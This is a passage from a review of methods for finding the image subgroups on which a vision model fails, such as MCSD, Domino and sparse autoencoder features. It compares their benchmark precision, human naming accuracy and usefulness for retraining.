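| λ | Accuracy on the slice | Compactness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 18.1% | 3.71 |
| 2.0 | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| 3.0 | 45.1% | 7.99 |

Yu and colleagues choose the λ that gives the highest compactness while keeping accuracy on the slice at least 15 points below overall accuracy. In this case they chose λ = 2.

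### What MCSD found

The main test used dcbench, a public collection of 886 test cases from the team behind Domino. The table gives the share of the top ten images that belonged to the known error slice. PlaneSpot, another clustering method, combines the audited model's confidence with a two-dimensional summary of its features.

| Method | Broken correlation | Rare | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
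| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD leads Domino by 9 to 11 points on each type of slice. It also has the highest compactness throughout, but compactness is what it maximises, so precision is the fairer comparison.

Yu and colleagues also applied MCSD to models without planted flaws. For blond people in CelebA, the sampled images from the slice all showed men. For people who aren't blond, the slice showed women in the vintage style of twentieth-century photographs, and accuracy on it was 75.7%, compared with 98.2% overall. For a detector of pedestrians and traffic lights, the slices consisted of pictures taken at night.

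In a set of chest X-rays, the slice for ill patients contained front views, and the slice for healthy patients contained side views from the left. This pattern would be consistent with a model that treats a side view as a sign of illness. Measuring accuracy separately for each combination of view and diagnosis would show whether the model does this.

MCSD doesn't seem to need an encoder trained on captions. When Yu and colleagues replaced CLIP with a network trained only on ImageNet's class labels, accuracy on the blond slice was 32.8% instead of 33.8%, and the sampled images still formed a coherent group.

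### Several groups per image

Most clustering methods put each image in one group, but a picture of a bird on water in dim light could belong to three. A sparse autoencoder allows this. It turns an encoder's vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all of which the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

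|x − x̂|² + s × Σ zⱼ

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and s sets the balance between them. Since the autoencoder can use only a few features per input, each feature tends to represent something that recurs across many inputs. Training requires no labels or text.

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features match things people recognise. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on DINOv3's encodings of small patches of ImageNet pictures. DINOv3 was itself trained on images without text. They then looked for the feature that best matched each class, such as "person" or "toilet", in ADE20K, a set of scenes in which people have outlined the objects. They counted a class as covered if its feature reached an average precision of 0.3, where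 1 is perfect.

| Method | Classes covered |
| --- | --- |
| k-means (ordinary clustering) | 2.6% |
| Principal component analysis | 7.9% |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 26.4% |
| Best variant of the autoencoder | 57.6% |

The best variant fixes the number of active features per patch and encourages earlier features in the list to be more general. Its lead is large, but 0.3 is a low bar. The researchers also needed the labels to pick the right feature out of 16,384, so the test shows only that a matching feature exists, and an auditor without labels might not notice it.

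On photographs of fish, the same method covered seven of ten labelled body parts and did worse on the rarer ones. This is a concern for audits because many error slices are rare.

A third experiment comes closer to an audit. Some butterflies of two *Heliconius* species look almost identical, and Beattie and colleagues ranked the features by how well they separated the two:

selectivity = 2 × |P − 0.5|

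P is the chance that a feature is stronger in a random picture of one species than in a random picture of the other. The researchers calculated it for three pairs of lookalike species. In each pair, a biologist on the team judged that the top feature, and 60% to 100% of the top five, matched known distinguishing traits, such as the fringe of the hindwing. The biologist knew which traits to expect, so this is rediscovery, as the researchers acknowledge.

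An auditor could rank features in the same way, comparing images the audited model answered correctly with images it answered incorrectly, instead of comparing two species. It would need a second set of images to confirm the findings. With 100 images in each group and 16,384 features to choose from, a feature unrelated to the errors could reach a selectivity of about 0.3 by chance.

### Features that split, leave gaps or change

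A concept that people see as one thing may spread over several features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a striped belly, which might split into one feature for stripes and another for the belly. Conversely, two things that usually appear together can merge into one feature. A general feature can also have gaps. For example, a "bird" feature might stay inactive on gulls because the autoencoder has a separate feature for them.

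Splitting a property among several features can hide an error slice. Suppose 60% of the wrong images and 10% of the right ones have some property. A single feature that detects it perfectly has a selectivity of 0.5. If the autoencoder divides the property evenly among four features, each has a selectivity of 0.125, which is well within the range expected by chance in the example above.

To test autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. They checked whether the features that had been matched to that attribute switched on when it appeared and off when it disappeared. Autoencoders with more features matched human annotations better but tended to respond less reliably in this test, so the researchers recommend a moderate number. Part of the better match is due to chance, because even an untrained autoencoder with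 random weights matches more annotations when it has more features.

Retraining the autoencoder can also change the features. Beattie and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Leask and others on the limits of feature stability. Their butterfly result was fairly robust, since similar features ranked very highly in other autoencoders they trained. An auditor could train several autoencoders and distrust a feature that appears in only one. A feature that recurs is more trustworthy, but all the autoencoders still share the same encoder and therefore its blind spots.

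### What each representation hides

Clustering in the audited model's own features is appealing because they must contain whatever affects its answer. But the model may represent images that it confuses in the same way. d'Eon and colleagues expect this on Waterbirds, where the features would mostly describe the background and Spotlight could do little to separate the kinds of bird.

Suppose a model gives the same features to 130 images of birds in bamboo, 100 of landbirds and 30 of waterbirds, and calls them all landbirds. Any region that contains them has an error rate of 23%, which may not stand out. If the auditor separates the images by true label before clustering, the 30 waterbirds form a group with an error rate of 100%. When two images have the same features and the same label, the model always gets both right or both wrong, so labels solve this part of the problem.

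Part of the problem remains, because the last layer mainly records how the model classified an image, and much less about why. Waterbirds that the model misclassified because of bamboo could end up in the same cluster as waterbirds it misclassified because of their small beaks, and a person would see no common theme. An earlier layer might separate these causes. In the butterfly experiment, layer 22 of the encoder gave consistently higher selectivity than layer 24, the last one.

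A different encoder can separate images that the audited model confuses, but it may not capture the features that model relies on. The failures would then be scattered across the encoder's space, with no dense region for clustering to find.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) reports such differences between CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to Brazilian scenes, including Rio de Janeiro and the national flag, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest features in DINOv2 did not reliably detect either concept, and the one nearest to "Brazil" responded most strongly to lamps. The researchers inspected the features by hand, and an encoder could still represent a concept without having a single feature for it.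 Still, an auditor that clusters failures in DINOv2's space would probably be worse at grouping pictures of crashes than one that uses CLIP's.

CLIP isn't better in general. When Beattie and colleagues switched from DINOv3 to Perception Encoder, which learned from images with text, coverage of the ADE20K classes fell from 57.6% to 9.2%. CLIP is also more sensitive than DINOv2 to camera type, which could help or hurt depending on whether the audited model relies on camera type. Running the same clustering in two spaces takes little extra compute, and a group that appears in only one of them is worth checking before dismissing it.

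### Can people name the groups correctly?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson and colleagues tested what happens when people describe such groups. They recruited 15 computer science students with some training in machine learning. The audited model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the study used its failures on five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

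Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images, with the model's errors marked. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors, which served as a baseline. The students didn't know which method had produced each group. For each group, they wrote down where they thought the model failed, marked the images that matched their description, and rated how hard the group was to describe.

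To check each description, the researchers then used CLIP to find likely matches among all the images of the object, confirmed up to 40 of them by eye, and measured the model's accuracy on those. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general. For 44 of the 180 descriptions, they couldn't find the 15 matching images they required, so the results cover the other 136.

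| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. That result is a little less certain than it looks, because 15 people wrote all the descriptions, with three describing each group.

PlaneSpot's groups looked just as coherent as Domino's but led to far fewer correct descriptions. Across the two methods, the number of images that fitted a description was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with whether the description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions.

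Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods themselves cause this by favouring errors. Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 photographs of giraffes next to trees wrong, the same rate as for other giraffes. A clustering method might show 20 of the photographs, including 15 of the errors. Every image shown fits "giraffes next to trees" and the model is right on only a quarter of them, but the hypothesis that it does worse on giraffes next to trees is false.

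People also disagreed about what they saw. All three students gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

These results are awkward for MCSD, since Yu and colleagues put more emphasis on compactness than on low accuracy when they compare methods. But they did measure accuracy on separate test images. They trained a small classifier to recognise the slice from an image's embedding and applied it to images that MCSD had never seen. Accuracy on those images was still low, which is good evidence that the slices are real. It doesn't confirm the names, because the slice may be only part of what a name like "pictures taken at night" covers. (MCSD may be somewhat less misleading than a method that collects only errors, since its compactness term also brings in similar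 images that the model gets right.)

Some groups may have no good name. *UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) clustered the features of a smile classifier. In one group of images with many errors, heat maps showed that the classifier's answer depended on something above the person's head. The researchers call it an "artifact" and say it may not correspond to any attribute a person could identify. Another group contained a similar artifact, but there the answer depended on the mouth and was usually right, so the artifact alone doesn't explain the errors.

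### Does naming bring the language model back?

An autoencoder with thousands of features produces too many groups for people to name, so researchers usually have a language model name them. They give the model some inputs that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, and ask it to describe what the strong ones share. A language model then uses the description to label other inputs, and the description scores well if those labels match the feature's activations.

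Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are still especially suited to discovering unknown concepts, though they accept that the features have done badly in several large tests. One test covered 113 tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and a classifier that used the autoencoder's features did no better overall than one that used the original vectors. But in those tests someone had already chosen the concept. The autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original vector, so it is a poor tool for detecting a known concept. However, a classifier trained to recognise basketball players can't list concepts that nobody has asked about.

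The best example comes from news headlines, where the task was to find out what makes people click. One method picked out predictive autoencoder features and then had a language model describe them. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly, and it also outperformed keyword and topic methods. Human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

Using a language model to describe the groups of images may reintroduce the problems caused by its vocabulary, hallucinations and expectations. Peng and colleagues partly address this by pointing out that once a concept has a name, someone can label the data for it directly and check whether it predicts the outcome, without using the feature. This catches a false description as long as the labels are right. If the same language model writes the description and the labels, it could make the same mistake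 twice, but someone else can still examine the images.

The check also doesn't help with a feature that the language model can't describe. Such a feature gets a low score, and an auditor that discards low-scoring features would lose the failures that caption-free clustering is best suited to find. A better rule would be to keep any feature that predicts errors on new data and, if its description is poor, to report the feature as a set of example images.

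### Clusters and captions on the same data

On CelebA, the two approaches found the same main failure. B2T found the keyword "man" for misclassified blond people with all five captioners, and MCSD's slice for the same class consisted of men. Each team trained its own classifiers, so the comparison is rough.

Zhang and colleagues' tests of SliceLens allow a closer comparison between clustering and captioning, because they also covered LADDER, which relies on captions. On NICO++ with the strongest correlation, LADDER was more precise than Domino but less precise than FACTS, both of which use clustering. On Waterbirds, both clustering methods beat LADDER. Whether a method uses captions or clusters seems to matter less than how well it uses the audited model's errors.

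Caption-free clustering should have its largest advantage on failures that have no name, but neither comparison includes any, because every slice in these benchmarks is named. Domino and FACTS also cluster in CLIP's embedding space, which CLIP learned from captions. The vintage photographs are perhaps the best hint of what clustering can add, since CelebA has no label for them. A good captioner might well have mentioned their style too, but Yu and colleagues compared MCSD only with other clustering methods.

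### Using a slice that nobody can name

A developer can collect more data for a slice without knowing what defines it. Yu and colleagues' small classifier can pick out similar images from a large unlabelled collection, and people then only need to add the ordinary labels, such as "blond" or "not blond". The same classifier could send doubtful images to a person once the model is in use.

To test whether the slices help repair the models, Yu and colleagues moved some validation images into the training set and retrained the models. They compared images chosen using the slices with the same number chosen at random.

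| Extra training images | CelebA, worst group | Chest X-rays, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Chosen at random | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| Chosen using the slices | 59.8% | 70.1% |

The gains are large, but most of the selection relied on names, since the researchers used existing labels to find blond men and the two X-ray views. Only the vintage photographs were added directly as a slice, because the dataset had no label for them. The worst group in CelebA is probably blond men, so it is hard to tell from the table what the vintage images contributed. A proper test of repairing a slice without naming it would add only the vintage images, then measure accuracy on new images from the same slice.

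Giving a slice more weight in training needs no extra data, but early attempts went badly. d'Eon and colleagues repeatedly found a new spotlight during training and gave the images in it more weight. With large spotlights (10% of the data), this made little difference and slowed learning. With small ones (1%), the model struggled to learn anything and its performance swung wildly. A fixed slice might work better than a changing one, though they don't report trying that.

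Extra weight is also harmful if the slice consists of wrong labels, because the model then learns the mistakes more thoroughly. A third type of slice in dcbench consists of mislabeled images, and MCSD finds it about as well as it finds rare objects. Someone should therefore look through the images before retraining, even if they can't say what the images have in common.

A developer can also use a sparse autoencoder to test whether an unnamed feature contributes to the errors. Stevens and colleagues change one feature, convert the list back into the encoder's format, add back whatever the reconstruction had lost, and run the rest of the model on the result. When they altered features for bird markings, the predicted species changed as expected. If switching off an unnamed feature removed many of the errors on a slice, while switching off other features of similar strength did not, the developer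 would have good evidence that the feature helps cause those errors. This test requires an autoencoder trained on the audited model's own activity.

The remaining option is to show the images to someone who knows the subject. d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on chest X-rays and recognised two of the groups, images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast. They couldn't interpret the others and attributed this to their lack of expertise in radiology. A radiologist might have been able to name those groups, or might have found that the images in each had nothing in common.

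The choice of images shown to the expert also matters. Krishnakumar and colleagues display each failing group next to the most similar group on which the model does well, which makes subtle differences easier to spot. Several of the students in Johnson and colleagues' study wanted to see more than the 20 images in a group, and one asked to search the dataset for other images that would test a description. The researchers suggest also showing people images that contradict their hypothesis. In the giraffe example, a page of correctly recognised giraffes next to trees would have been enough to reject the false hypothesis.
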